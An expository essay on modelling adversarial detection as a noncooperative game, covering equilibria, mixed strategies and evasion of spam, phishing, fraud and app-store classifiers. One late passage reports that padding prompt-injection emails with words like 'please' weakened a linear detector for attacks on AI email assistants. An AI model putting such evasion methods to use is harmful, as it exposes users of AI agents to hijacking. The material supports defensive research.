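# Attackers and Detectors as Players in a Noncooperative Game

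## What is a noncooperative game, and what is an equilibrium of one?

Adversarial detection is the task of telling malicious inputs from ordinary ones while someone is trying to get the malicious ones through. Spam filters, malware scanners, intrusion alarms and programs that look for forged photographs all do this. It differs from other sorting problems because attackers change the inputs in response to the detection rule. Spammers reword their messages once a filter starts catching them, the filter's owners retrain it on the new wording, and the spammers reword again. Because spam depends on the filter, testing filters against today's spam isn't enough to determine which is best. Researchers in computer security, machine learning and signal processing therefore often model the contest as a mathematical game. The attacker chooses or alters inputs so that a malicious one passes as ordinary,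 and the defender chooses the detector, the rule that labels each input malicious or ordinary.

They use the theory of noncooperative games. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had founded game theory with a book whose account of games with many players was based on coalitions. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, instead assumed that each participant acts "without collaboration or communication with any of the others". Nash and Shapley took this approach to poker because the customary ethics of the card table rule out side payments and deals before play. A game is noncooperative if nobody can make a binding agreement, whether or not the players are hostile to each other. Two firms setting prices play a noncooperative game, and so do two drivers deciding which side of an unmarked road to take. Attackers and defenders also meet this condition.

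Game theory assumes that players pursue well-defined objectives and take account of what they know or expect of each other's behaviour (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1994, *A course in game theory*). Either assumption may fail for a real attacker, but the definitions below rely on both.

### Players, strategies and payoffs

Osborne (2005), in *Strategic and extensive games*, defines a strategic game by its players, the actions open to each, and each player's preferences over combinations of everyone's actions. If the attacker and defender each cared only about their own action, they would face two separate decision problems, not a game. Numbers called payoffs usually represent the preferences, and each player tries to maximize their own payoff, on average if chance plays a part.

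An action can be something complex, such as a point in a space, a full plan for reacting to events, or a function from one set to another. A detector is a function from inputs to labels, so choosing one counts as a single action even if the detector then sorts a million messages. A pure strategy is a definite choice of one action.

In this model, each player commits to a strategy before knowing what the other has picked. Real defenders often release a detector first, and attackers can then study it. That situation requires a different model, the Stackelberg game.

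A defender wants few false positives, which are ordinary inputs flagged as malicious, and few false negatives, which are malicious inputs let through. Most detectors compute a score for each input and flag those that score above a threshold. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 ordinary messages and 90 of 100 malicious ones score above it. The false positive rate is then 5%, the detection rate 90% and the false negative rate 10%. Raising the threshold lowers both the false positive rate and the detection rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate, with one point for each threshold. Random guessing gives a diagonal line, where the two rates are equal, and a good detector's curve bends away from it towards the corner where the detection rate is 100% and the false positive rate is zero. The curve depends on the particular set of malicious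 inputs as well as the detector, so it moves if the attacker changes those inputs.

### Best responses and equilibrium

When two players have a few strategies each, a payoff matrix describes the whole game. These are Osborne's payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two suspects held for the same crime can each stay quiet or inform on the other ("fink"). The row player's payoff is listed first.

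| | Quiet | Fink |
|---|---|---|
| **Quiet** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Fink** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against a given strategy of the opponent. Fink is the best response to Quiet, since 3 beats 2, and also to Fink, since 1 beats 0. Because it pays more whatever the other suspect does, Fink strictly dominates Quiet. (If a strategy never does worse than another and sometimes does better, it dominates weakly.)

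A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others. In symbols, the combination a* is an equilibrium if

u_i(a*) ≥ u_i(a_i, a*_−i)

for every player i and every alternative a_i, where u_i is player i's payoff and a*_−i stands for what everyone else does in a*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma only (Fink, Fink) passes this test. No equilibrium ever contains a strictly dominated strategy, so an analyst can strike such strategies out before starting. Weakly dominated ones need more care, because some equilibria do use them.

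Both suspects would prefer (Quiet, Quiet) to the equilibrium, so an equilibrium need not be the best outcome for the players. It means only that no player can gain by changing their action alone. In Osborne's account of how an equilibrium might arise, people from large populations play the game repeatedly with strangers, learn from experience what opponents do, and settle on actions from which nobody gains by switching. A game may have more than one equilibrium. If two players get 1 each for both choosing B, 2 each for both choosing C, and nothing otherwise, then (B, B) and (C, C) are both equilibria, although both players prefer the second.

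In a zero-sum game, one player's gain always equals the other's loss. The suspects can gain or lose together, so their game is nonzero-sum. Detection is zero-sum if the only thing at stake is whether the malicious input gets through. It is often nonzero-sum, because a false positive harms the defender without helping the attacker, and the effort an attacker puts into an elaborate attack doesn't benefit the defender. The zero-sum case is simpler, and most of the ideas already appear in it.

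### Two attack methods and two tunings

Suppose an attacker has two methods of getting a malicious input past a detector, and the defender can tune the detector to catch one or the other. Both tunings raise the same number of false alarms, so only detection matters. The entries give the probability that the detector catches the attack.

| | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Tuned to 1** | 0.9 | 0.3 |
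| **Tuned to 2** | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The defender's payoff is the entry and the attacker's is its negative.

No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium here, because one player can always do better by switching. If the detector is tuned to 1 and the attacker uses method 1, the attacker can cut detection from 0.9 to 0.3 by switching to method 2. The defender can then raise it to 0.8 by retuning to 2. The attacker can lower it to 0.2 by returning to method 1, and the defender can raise it to 0.9 by returning to tuning 1, which brings them back to the first pair.

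Tuning 1 catches at least 0.30 of attacks whatever the attacker does, and tuning 2 at least 0.20, so the best guarantee from a fixed tuning is 0.30. The attacker can hold detection to 0.90 with method 1 and to 0.80 with method 2. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Zero Sum Games*, call a strategy with the best worst case a maxminimizer. They show that the first player's best guarantee (the maxmin, here 0.30) can never exceed the lowest payoff to which the second player can hold the first (the minmax, here 0.80), and that the two are equal in any zero-sum game with an equilibrium. Here they differ by 0.50, which confirms that no pure equilibrium exists. The gap can also be read as what a side loses by being predictable, since detection is 0.30 when the attacker knows the tuning and 0.80 when the defender knows the method.

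Always retuning to the last attack does not help. Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, describes a process of this sort, called best response dynamics, in which each player responds to the opponent's previous move. Osborne notes that it does not allow for a player working out what the opponent is doing. An attacker who did work this out could alternate the two methods. The detector would then always have the wrong tuning and would catch 0.3 and 0.2 of attacks in turn, averaging 0.25, which is worse than never retuning.

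The way out is to randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, from which the player draws. Let the defender tune to 1 with probability p. The chance of catching each method is then

- method 1: 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p
- method 2: 0.3p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.5p

The chance of catching method 1 rises with p, and the chance of catching method 2 falls. The attacker will pick the method less likely to be caught, so the detection probability the defender can guarantee is highest when the two chances are equal. Setting them equal gives 1.2p = 0.6, so p = 1/2, and both chances are 0.55. Any other p lowers one of them below 0.55. At p = 0.6 the detector catches method 2 with probability 0.5, and at p = 0.4 it catches method 1 with probability 0.48.

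Now let the attacker use method 1 with probability q. The detector catches the attack with probability

- tuned to 1: 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.6q
- tuned to 2: 0.2q + 0.8(1 − q) = 0.8 − 0.6q

These are equal when 1.2q = 0.5, so q = 5/12, and again both come to 0.55. The defender can guarantee an average of at least 0.55, and the attacker can hold that average to at most 0.55. Neither can do better against a competent opponent, so 0.55 is the value of the game. By choosing randomly between two tunings that guarantee only 0.30 and 0.20 on their own, the defender guarantees an average of 0.55.

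The calculation relied on the fact that a player's average payoff from a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs from the pure strategies in it. If one of those gave a lower payoff than another, the player would gain by shifting probability to the better one. Osborne turns this into a test for finite games. A set of mixed strategies is an equilibrium exactly when, for every player, all the pure strategies used with positive probability give the same expected payoff and no unused one gives a higher payoff.

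Mixing also changes which strategies are worth having. Suppose the defender is offered a compromise tuning that catches either method with probability 0.5. It is the best fixed choice, since the best guarantee from the other two tunings is 0.30, and neither of them dominates it. But tossing a coin between those two catches either method with probability 0.55. This mixture strictly dominates the compromise, so a defender who can randomise should never use the compromise.

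Because of the indifference condition, each player's probabilities depend on the *opponent's* payoffs. Suppose the defender improves tuning 1 so that it always catches method 1, raising the 0.9 to 1.0. The defender now uses tuning 1 less often, 6/13 of the time instead of half, because the attacker uses method 1 less and the defender has to guard against method 2. The improvement still raises the value from 0.55 to about 0.57. Osborne and Rubinstein ask students to prove that raising some of a player's payoffs in a zero-sum game can never leave that player worse off in equilibrium, and to find nonzero-sum games in which it does.

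The same logic applies to deterrence in nonzero-sum games. *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2005) gives the example of a night guard who may sleep and an officer who may inspect. The officer's payoff is 3 for leaving an alert guard alone, 2 for inspecting one, 0 for missing a sleeper and 1 for catching one. If the guard sleeps with probability s, the officer is indifferent when 3(1 − s) = 2(1 − s) + s, which gives s = 1/2. The guard's own payoffs don't appear in that equation, so under a harsher punishment the guard still sleeps half the time, and the officer just inspects less often. If the officer's reward for a catch rises from 1 to 9, however, the guard sleeps only one night in ten. Applied to detection, such a model implies that heavier penalties on attackers save the defender effort without reducing attacks, at least as long as both sides keep mixing. This conclusion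 comes from a two-by-two game and depends on the assumption that both players have settled into equilibrium.

### When an equilibrium must exist

It was no accident that the defender's guarantee and the attacker's met at 0.55. Von Neumann's minimax theorem, which he proved in 1928, covers every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies. Writing U(p, q) for the first player's average payoff when the players use mixed strategies p and q, it states that

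max_p min_q U(p, q) = min_q max_p U(p, q) = v.

The number v is the value of the game. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, observed that in the zero-sum case this theorem is equivalent to the existence of an equilibrium, and that all equilibria of such a game give the players the same payoffs. The equilibria are also interchangeable, meaning that any equilibrium strategy of one side forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other. A defender therefore doesn't need to guess which equilibrium the attacker has in mind. This advantage disappears outside the zero-sum case, where, according to *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games* (2012), there is no hope of pinpointing the expected outcome in the same way.

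Nash proved that every game with finitely many players, each with finitely many pure strategies, has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies. His 1951 proof starts with any combination of mixed strategies. For each player, Nash computes the gain from switching to each pure strategy, counting a loss as zero. He adds each gain to that strategy's current probability, then rescales the player's probabilities so that they sum to one. In the detection game, if both sides choose each of their two options with probability one half, tuning 1 catches 0.60 of attacks, compared with an average of 0.55. Switching to tuning 1 therefore gains 0.05 and switching to tuning 2 gains nothing, so the probability of tuning 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.55/1.05, or about 0.524. The attacker's two methods do equally well, so the attacker's probabilities don't change.

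This rule is a continuous map from combinations of strategies to combinations of strategies. Brouwer's fixed point theorem, a standard result in topology, guarantees that the rule leaves some combination unchanged. Nash then shows that such a combination must be an equilibrium. Among the pure strategies a player is using, at least one does no better than the player's average, so its gain is zero. If any other strategy had a positive gain, the rescaling would shrink the first one's probability, and the combination would change. So all the gains are zero, and no player can improve by switching.

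The proof establishes that an equilibrium exists but gives little help in finding one. It also requires the game to be finite. Suppose two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins. Against any mixed strategy, a player can name a number high enough to win with a probability as close to 1 as they like. In an equilibrium neither player could gain by switching, so each would have to win with probability 1. They can't both win, so the game has no equilibrium. For infinite games, Osborne gives a result by Irving Glicksberg that a mixed equilibrium exists if each strategy set is a compact convex subset of ordinary space (closed, bounded and without gaps or dents) and the payoffs are continuous.

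The continuity condition in particular can fail in detection games. Suppose a detector flags every file whose alteration measures t or more, and the attacker profits more from larger alterations that get through. The attacker then has no best response, because the payoff rises as the alteration approaches t but drops at t itself, and there is no largest number below t. Such games may still have equilibria, and economists have proved existence under weaker conditions, but each game has to be checked. *Best-Response Equilibrium* (Milchtaich, 2020) proposes a broader notion of equilibrium that applies even where no best response exists.

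Everything on a computer is finite, so Nash's theorem guarantees that a game played on one has an equilibrium. But the payoff matrix can be far too large to write out. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades, for example, has 256^10,000 possible versions.

### Why mix when indifferent?

At equilibrium in the detection game, both tunings catch 0.55 of attacks, so the defender would lose nothing by using tuning 1 every time instead of tossing the coin. Osborne concedes that in a mixed equilibrium no player has an incentive to choose the equilibrium probabilities over other ways of weighting the same actions. He adds that the theory does not assume players choose their probabilities *in order to* keep the opponent indifferent. The equilibrium probabilities are those at which neither side can gain by changing its own.

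The oldest answer is that a player randomises deliberately to keep the opponent from knowing which action to expect. Osborne and Rubinstein call this the naive interpretation. They grant that poker players bluff and governments audit taxpayers at random, but object that a tax authority wants taxpayers to know its policy and is far from indifferent between audit rates. In a zero-sum detection game, this objection seems to me to support randomising.

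The defender is indifferent only while the attacker stays at 5/12. If the attacker can learn the defender's habits and respond to them, the defender gets 0.30 by always using tuning 1, 0.50 with a 60–40 mix and 0.55 with an even mix. The even mix is then strictly best, and it stays safe even if the attacker discovers it, as long as the result of each toss remains secret.

Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, explained mixed equilibria without having players toss a coin. He supposed that each player's payoffs vary slightly in ways only that player can see. For example, suppose tuning 1 carries a small penalty for the defender and method 1 a small penalty for the attacker, measured in units of detection probability. Each penalty is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, independently of the other, and a negative penalty is a bonus. Each player then almost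 always has a strictly better option. In equilibrium, the defender tunes to 1 whenever the penalty for doing so is below about 0.003, and the attacker uses method 1 whenever its penalty is below about −0.016. Because neither player can see the other's penalty, the defender appears to tune to 1 with probability 0.514 and the attacker appears to use method 1 with probability 0.419. If the penalties range only between −0.01 and 0.01, these probabilities become 0.501 and 0.417, closer to the mixed equilibrium's 1/2 and 5/12. Harsanyi proved that almost any mixed equilibrium arises as a limit of this kind, a result known as purification.

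Other interpretations of a mixed strategy also don't require the individual to randomize. In a population of attackers, 5/12 can be the share who always use method 1. Or the attacker can make one definite choice, with 5/12 being the probability the defender assigns to method 1. Osborne and Rubinstein complain that this last interpretation predicts very little, since it is consistent with any action that is a best response to the beliefs.

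People may not behave as any of these readings require. Osborne and Rubinstein report results for a zero-sum game in which the first player wins 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium, each player chooses A with probability 1/3. Of 2,049 people in the first role, 65% chose A, apparently drawn by the larger prize, while 82% of the 1,780 people in the second role chose B. At those frequencies, the first player would win about 0.52 on average, whereas the equilibrium mix would guarantee an average of 0.67.

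In detection, purification and the population reading describe attackers fairly well, because attackers are often many, with different tools and skills that the defender cannot see. A defender running one detector against all of them is not a population, and small private variations in its payoffs do little to hide its choices if attackers can probe the detector repeatedly, so it has to randomise on purpose. Reny and Robson, in *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, combine concealment and private information in a single model, in which each player privately assigns some probability to the opponent's finding out their mixed strategy. They show that, outside exceptional cases, any well-behaved mixed equilibrium of the original game can be approximated by an equilibrium of this enlarged game in which almost every player strictly prefers what they are doing.

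## How is the detection of attacks written as a game?

The two-tunings example started from a finished payoff matrix. Anyone modelling a real spam filter or malware scanner has to build the matrix first by deciding what the attacker can do to an input, which detectors the defender can deploy, and what each outcome is worth to each side. Much of the answer depends on these decisions.

### What the attacker may change, and at what cost

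Most models deal with evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters an input after the defender has trained the detector. The attacker starts from the version they would send if nobody were checking, such as the email with the best sales pitch, and every change to it takes effort or weakens the attack. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) models this in two ways. In one, the attacker has a distortion budget. They look for the least distorting alteration that gets past the detector, and send the original if that alteration exceeds the budget. In the other, the attacker weighs the effort and weakening each change involves against how much more innocent it makes the input look. This attacker may keep altering the input well beyond what is needed to get past the detector, whereas one with a budget stops as soon as the input gets through.

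If a model doesn't limit how attackers can alter their data, it can produce attacks that no real attacker would use. In *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025) trained a toy classifier to flag the email "Your account has been compromised! Click here to recover it". Changing the wording to "Your account is in danger! Click here to fix it" gets the email past the classifier and keeps its message. But a string of meaningless letters scores even better on the attacker's objective, so an unrestricted attacker would send gibberish. A defender who trains against that attacker prepares for emails no spammer would send, and does worse on real ones. Benfield and colleagues therefore require the altered text to stay close to the original on a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match. The reworded email scores 0.992 and the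 gibberish 0.735, so a minimum of 0.9 rules out only the gibberish.

The attacker's costs can matter more than the type of classifier. In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) assign a cost to each change that a phishing website can make to look legitimate. Changes that take days, such as installing a free security certificate, cost 1 or 2, and those that take weeks or months, such as building up traffic, cost 4 or 8. They tested four classifiers whose accuracy on unaltered sites ranged from 93% to 97%. The median lowest cost of evasion was 2 for all four, and three low-cost features accounted for more than 80% of the changes. Allagan and colleagues conclude that no classifier can raise this median unless the defender changes the features or the costs of altering them. Their proof covers only classifiers that a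 given share of sites can already evade with a single lowest-cost change, so it comes close to restating its premise, and the agreement among the four classifiers is better evidence for the conclusion.

### Which detectors the defender may choose

In principle the defender can pick any function from inputs to labels. With n yes-or-no features there are 2^n possible inputs and 2^(2^n) such functions, so five features give 32 inputs and more than four billion detectors. Modellers usually narrow the choice by fixing the detector's form. For example, the defender might choose only the weights of a linear classifier, which scores each input by a weighted sum of its features.

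Considering only some classifiers can exclude the best detectors. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) start from every possible classifier, because the ones worth using depend on what the attacker is trying to gain.

### Are the interests exactly opposed?

In the model of Dritsoula and colleagues, an attacker who chooses attack v gets

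U_A = R(v) − c_d · d(v)

and the defender gets

U_D = −U_A − ((1 − p)/p) · c_fa · F.

Here R(v) is the reward from the attack, d(v) is 1 if the detector flags it and 0 otherwise, and c_d is the attacker's penalty for being detected. The probability that a given user is an attacker is p, the penalty for a false alarm is c_fa, and F is the false positive rate. The attacker keeps R(v) even when caught. This assumption suits a malicious app that earns money before the app store removes it but, as Dritsoula and colleagues acknowledge, not a spam email that the filter blocks before anyone reads it.

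The game is nonzero-sum because the last term in the defender's payoff has no counterpart in the attacker's. Suppose 20 of 100 emails are spam. Each spam email that gets through adds 1 to the attacker's payoff and subtracts 1 from the defender's, while each false alarm subtracts 10 from the defender's.

| Filter | Spam let through | Ordinary emails flagged | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
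|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lenient** | 10 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| **Strict** | 5 | 2 | 5 | −25 |

Switching from the lenient filter to the strict one lowers the attacker's payoff by 5 and the defender's by 15, so the game is not zero-sum.

Games like this one are still close to zero-sum. The attacker can't affect how many ordinary emails the filter flags, so adding the defender's loss from false alarms to the attacker's payoff doesn't change the attacker's best responses. With that addition, the strict filter gives 25 and −25, and the game is zero-sum with the same equilibria. Dritsoula and colleagues use an equivalence of this kind to solve their model.

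The equivalence can fail if the two sides value the same attacks in different proportions. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, give the example of a fraudster who wants the most profit from stolen account details and an email provider that wants to catch spam with almost no false positives. A missed spam email uses the provider's storage and processing according to its size, which may have little to do with how much the sender earns from it. A provider that assumes its opponent wants to do as much damage as possible will guard against attacks that nobody has a reason to make, and its filter may be worse at catching the attacks that do occur.

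### Spam filtering as a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, made these choices for spam in an early machine-learning model of the contest. The defender chooses a classifier C, which labels each email, and the attacker chooses a rule A, which turns each spam email x into an altered version A(x). Ordinary emails stay as they are. The two sides maximize

U_C = Σ P(x, y) [u_C(C(A(x)), y) − V(x)]

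U_A = Σ P(x, y) [u_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))]

where the sums run over all emails x and their true classes y, and P(x, y) is the probability of each combination. V(x) is the defender's cost of measuring the features, which is negligible for spam but large in fields such as counter-terrorism. W is the attacker's cost of making the changes. The remaining terms, u_C and u_A, are the payoffs from each outcome:

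| Outcome | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Spam flagged | 1 | 0 |
| Spam let through | −1 | 20 |
| Ordinary email flagged | −10 | 0 |
| Ordinary email let through | 1 | 0 |

Dalvi and colleagues also tried false-positive penalties of 100 and 1,000.

The defender starts with naive Bayes, which was then the standard method for filtering spam. It treats each word as separate evidence and adds up the words' log odds, the logarithm of how many times likelier each word is in spam than in ordinary mail. With the payoffs above, flagging an email is worthwhile only if the odds that it is spam exceed (1 + 10)/(1 + 1) = 5.5, or a probability of about 85%. A penalty of 1,000 instead of 10 raises this threshold to 99.8%.

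The attacker knows the filter and wants the cheapest way under its threshold. Let gap(x) be the amount by which the email's log odds exceed the threshold. For each feature i and each new value v it could take, let w_iv be the cost of the change and g_iv the resulting fall in log odds. Let δ_iv be 1 if the attacker makes the change and 0 if not. The attacker then solves an integer program:

minimize Σ w_iv δ_iv

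subject to Σ g_iv δ_iv ≥ gap(x), with at most one new value for each feature.

Dalvi and colleagues call the resulting email the minimum cost camouflage of x. The attacker sends this email if it costs less than the 20 gained by getting through, and otherwise sends x unchanged.

If all words have the same cost, the attacker adds those with the strongest effect first. Unequal costs make the problem harder. Suppose the gap is 3. Adding "syntax" lowers the log odds by 3 at a cost of 4, "thesis" lowers them by 2 at a cost of 2, and "vowel" lowers them by 2 at a cost of 2.5. A spammer who starts with the words that lower the log odds most per unit of cost adds "thesis" and "vowel" for a total cost of 4.5, although "syntax" alone would close the gap at a cost of 4. In general the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Rounding the log odds to whole numbers gives a practical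 method that can be made as accurate as the attacker likes.

The defender now replies to this attacker. Of all the probabilities in the filter, the attacker has changed only one, the likelihood of seeing a given email x′ if it is spam. The corrected likelihood is

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x for which A(x) = x′.

The new filter adds together the probabilities of all the spam emails that the attacker would turn into x′, including x′ itself if the attacker would leave it alone. Suppose x′ has probability 0.001 among unaltered spam and 0.004 among ordinary emails, and spam and ordinary mail are equally common. The odds that x′ is spam are then 0.25, and naive Bayes lets it through. But if the attacker would also turn two other spam emails, with probabilities 0.02 and 0.01, into x′, the corrected likelihood is 0.031. The odds rise to 7.75, and the new filter flags it.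 Listing every possible original would take too long, so Dalvi and colleagues count only those that differ from x′ by a single change, which worked well in practice.

They tested both filters on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 ordinary emails from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam emails that the list had received. The simulated spammer could add words at a cost of 1 each, add words at a cost of 0.1 per letter, or replace words with synonyms at a cost of 1 each. These are the errors with a false-positive penalty of 10:

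| Spam | Naive Bayes: missed | Naive Bayes: false positives | Adversary-aware: missed | Adversary-aware: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 94 | 2 | – | – |
| Words added | 481 | 2 | 93 | 0 |
| Words added, priced by length | 477 | 2 | 94 | 0 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 2 | 164 | 1 |

Once the spammer could add words, naive Bayes was worse than no filter, because it caught no spam and still flagged two ordinary emails. The adversary-aware classifier did about as well against camouflaged spam as naive Bayes did against unaltered spam. Replacing words with synonyms hurt naive Bayes less than adding words did, but was harder for the adversary-aware classifier to undo.

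These results show the value of a correct model of the attacker, since the simulated spammer followed the procedure that the defender had assumed. The absence of false positives depends on the same assumption. If naive Bayes would flag an email but a few easily added words would get it through, a rational spammer would never send it unchanged. The new filter therefore gives such an email a corrected likelihood of zero and passes it as ordinary. By the same formula, a spammer who disguised nothing would get most of their spam through.

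### Why the two sides never settled

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the contest for more rounds. In each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes model to imitate the defender's current filter and camouflaged the spam against that model, and the defender then adapted. The adversary-aware classifier beat plain naive Bayes in every round, but the two sides never reached an equilibrium, and the defender's utility alternated between two values.

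The cause was the supply of "good" words, which a filter treats as signs of ordinary mail. If "conference" is one of them, spammers add it to their emails, and a model trained on those emails no longer counts it in an email's favour. The spammers then switch to other words, so "conference" disappears from spam. The next model is trained on that spam and treats "conference" as a good word again, so the spammers return to it. The two tunings produced the same kind of loop, in which each side always responded to the opponent's last move.

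Apart from this simulation, Dalvi and colleagues computed one move by each side, which Li and Vorobeychik describe as "the first two steps of best response dynamics". The adversary-aware classifier is a best response to a spammer who is attacking a different filter, so the classifier and the spammer are not in equilibrium. Dalvi and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists if every alteration either costs one unit or is impossible. They left the general case open, partly because they doubted that real opponents play optimally.

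Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, asked whether such a cycle has to continue. In their simulations, an attack that gets through earns the attacker 1 minus a times the size of the alteration, so a higher a reduces the payoff from disguise. The attacker chooses an alteration knowing that the defender will see it and retrain. When both kinds of error counted equally against the defender, an attacker who changed nothing earned 0.193 on average. With no penalty for alterations, this rose to 0.495, but at a = 0.2 the best alteration they found earned only 0.204. At that penalty, both the attacker and the defender have little reason to change strategy. The search was approximate and the data artificial, so the figures illustrate how a penalty can end the cycle but don't show that real spammers face one that high.

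### Attackers who do not know the filter

Spammers rarely have access to a filter's weights. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) called it unrealistic to assume that they do, and modeled an attacker who experiments instead. The attacker starts with one email that the filter flags and one that it passes, and can test whether the filter flags any other email. The attacker tries to find the version of the attack they most prefer among those that get through, without necessarily learning the whole filter. Lowd and Meek call a family of classifiers "ACRE learnable" (for adversarial classifier reverse engineering) if the attacker can always do this with a number of tests that grows only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the descriptions of the classifier and the two starting emails.

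Linear classifiers are easy to evade if the features are continuous. The attacker varies one feature at a time until the label flips, which reveals the feature's relative weight. They then change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, which lets them evade the classifier at a cost as close to the minimum as they like.

Yes-or-no features, such as whether a word is present, are harder to probe because each can change only once and the attacker may need to change many of them. Even finding out whether a particular word ever affects the label is NP-complete. But if every change counts equally, Lowd and Meek's algorithm always finds an email that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes. It starts with the ordinary email, treating it as a heavily altered version of the spam. It undoes the alterations one at a time wherever the result still passes, then tries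 to replace any two of the remaining ones with a single new one, and stops when neither step works. If some other passing email needed fewer than half as many changes, at least one of those changes would have to do more to get the email through than two of the current ones combined, and the algorithm would have made that swap instead of stopping.

Lowd and Meek tried this on two linear classifiers, a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that their recipients had labelled. The attacker could add or remove any of 23,000 English words. The median attack took 261,000 test messages and 23 word changes against naive Bayes, and 119,000 messages and 10 changes against the maximum entropy filter. When the attacker used only the 1,000 most common words, the medians fell to 25,000 and 10,000 messages, but the attacks needed a few more changes. More than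 half the successful attacks were within 17% of the minimum cost, and none exceeded it by more than 50%. However, 16% of the runs against naive Bayes and 28% of those against the maximum entropy filter failed at the outset, because swapping words in the body of the two starting emails never revealed a word that changed the filter's decision.

A mail provider might well notice tens of thousands of test messages, though Lowd and Meek say that knowledge of the field can reduce the number considerably. The filter also did not change while the attacker probed it. Lowd and Meek solved the attacker's side of the game and left open whether what an attacker learns today would still work on a filter the defender retrains often.

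Attackers still benefit from knowing which words to use. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) tests a linear detector for emails that try to hijack AI assistants. Repeating the words with the most negative weights, including "please" and "minutes", reduced detection, but padding the attacks with random harmless email text did not.

The best defence also depends on what the attacker knows. Gaikwad (2026), in *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, considers a fraud filter that accepts transactions with a risk score below a threshold and can send 30% of them to review without giving an answer. It can choose that 30% at random or choose the transactions closest to the threshold. Reviewing the closest ones is better against a fraudster who knows the threshold and aims just under it, since random review lets 70% of such attempts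 through. But it can backfire against a fraudster who is still looking for the threshold, because each review shows that the threshold is near.

When the filter uses a single score, a fraudster needs about as many queries to find the threshold under random review as when the filter withholds answers near it, because the accept and reject answers alone are enough to locate it. Gaikwad proves that the difference can be large for classifiers with more complicated boundaries. In the worst case, locating the boundary to within an error ε takes a number of queries proportional to 1/ε under random review, but only to log(1/ε) if the filter withholds answers near the boundary.

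## What does a detector in equilibrium look like?

The adversary-aware spam filter of Dalvi and colleagues was a best response to one particular spammer, and when both sides kept adapting they never settled. Dritsoula and colleagues instead worked out every equilibrium of their classification game. Its payoffs, once more, are

U_A = R(v) − c_d · d(v)

U_D = −U_A − ((1 − p)/p) · c_fa · F

As before, d(v) is 1 if the detector flags input v and 0 if not. The false positive rate F is the sum of P_N(v) over the flagged inputs, where P_N(v) is the probability that an ordinary user sends v. Ordinary users don't react to the detector, so P_N is fixed. The factor (1 − p)/p is the number of ordinary users per attacker, so U_D is the defender's payoff per attacker. Both sides know all these quantities and choose at the same time.

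Suppose an app store checks how many permissions each new app requests. Malicious apps earn more if they request more permissions, but ordinary apps sometimes need many too.

| Permissions | Reward to attacker, R | Share of ordinary apps, P_N |
|---|---|---|
| **Few** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Some** | 2 | 0.3 |
| **Many** | 3 | 0.1 |

One app in five is malicious (p = 0.2), so there are four ordinary apps for each malicious one. A ban costs a malicious developer 4 in future income (c_d), and each false alarm costs the store 2 (c_fa). Flagging every app would therefore cost the store 4 × 2 = 8 in false alarms for each malicious app.

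### Why thresholds are enough

With three possible inputs the store has 2³ = 8 rules to choose from, since it can flag or pass each one. If it draws a rule at random, let π(v) be the probability that the rule flags v. The expected payoffs are then

U_A = R(v) − c_d · π(v)

U_D = −U_A − ((1 − p)/p) · c_fa · Σ P_N(v′) π(v′)

The payoffs depend on the individual rules only through π(v), the probability that input v is detected. For example, flagging "some" half the time and "many" the other half gives the same payoffs as flagging both half the time and neither the other half, because each input has a one-half chance of detection either way. So the defender only has to choose π(v) for each input.

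In equilibrium, the chance of detection π(v) never falls as the reward rises. If attackers never use some input that ordinary users do send, flagging it catches nobody and causes false alarms, so π(v) is zero there. Its reward can't be higher than that of the inputs attackers do use, or they would switch to it and never be caught. If attackers use two inputs, both must give them the same payoff, so the one with the higher reward must have the higher chance of detection. This argument doesn't cover inputs that no ordinary user sends, but Dritsoula and colleagues show that the defender can set π(v) for those inputs to keep the same order without changing either side's payoff.

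The defender can produce any such π by randomizing over threshold rules, which flag every input whose reward is at least t. It uses the threshold at each reward with probability equal to the increase in π from the next lower reward. For example, to flag "some" with probability 1/4 and "many" with probability 1/2, the store sets the threshold at 2 with probability 1/4 and at 3 with probability 1/4, and otherwise flags nothing. The threshold at 2 flags both kinds of app, and the threshold at 3 flags only "many".

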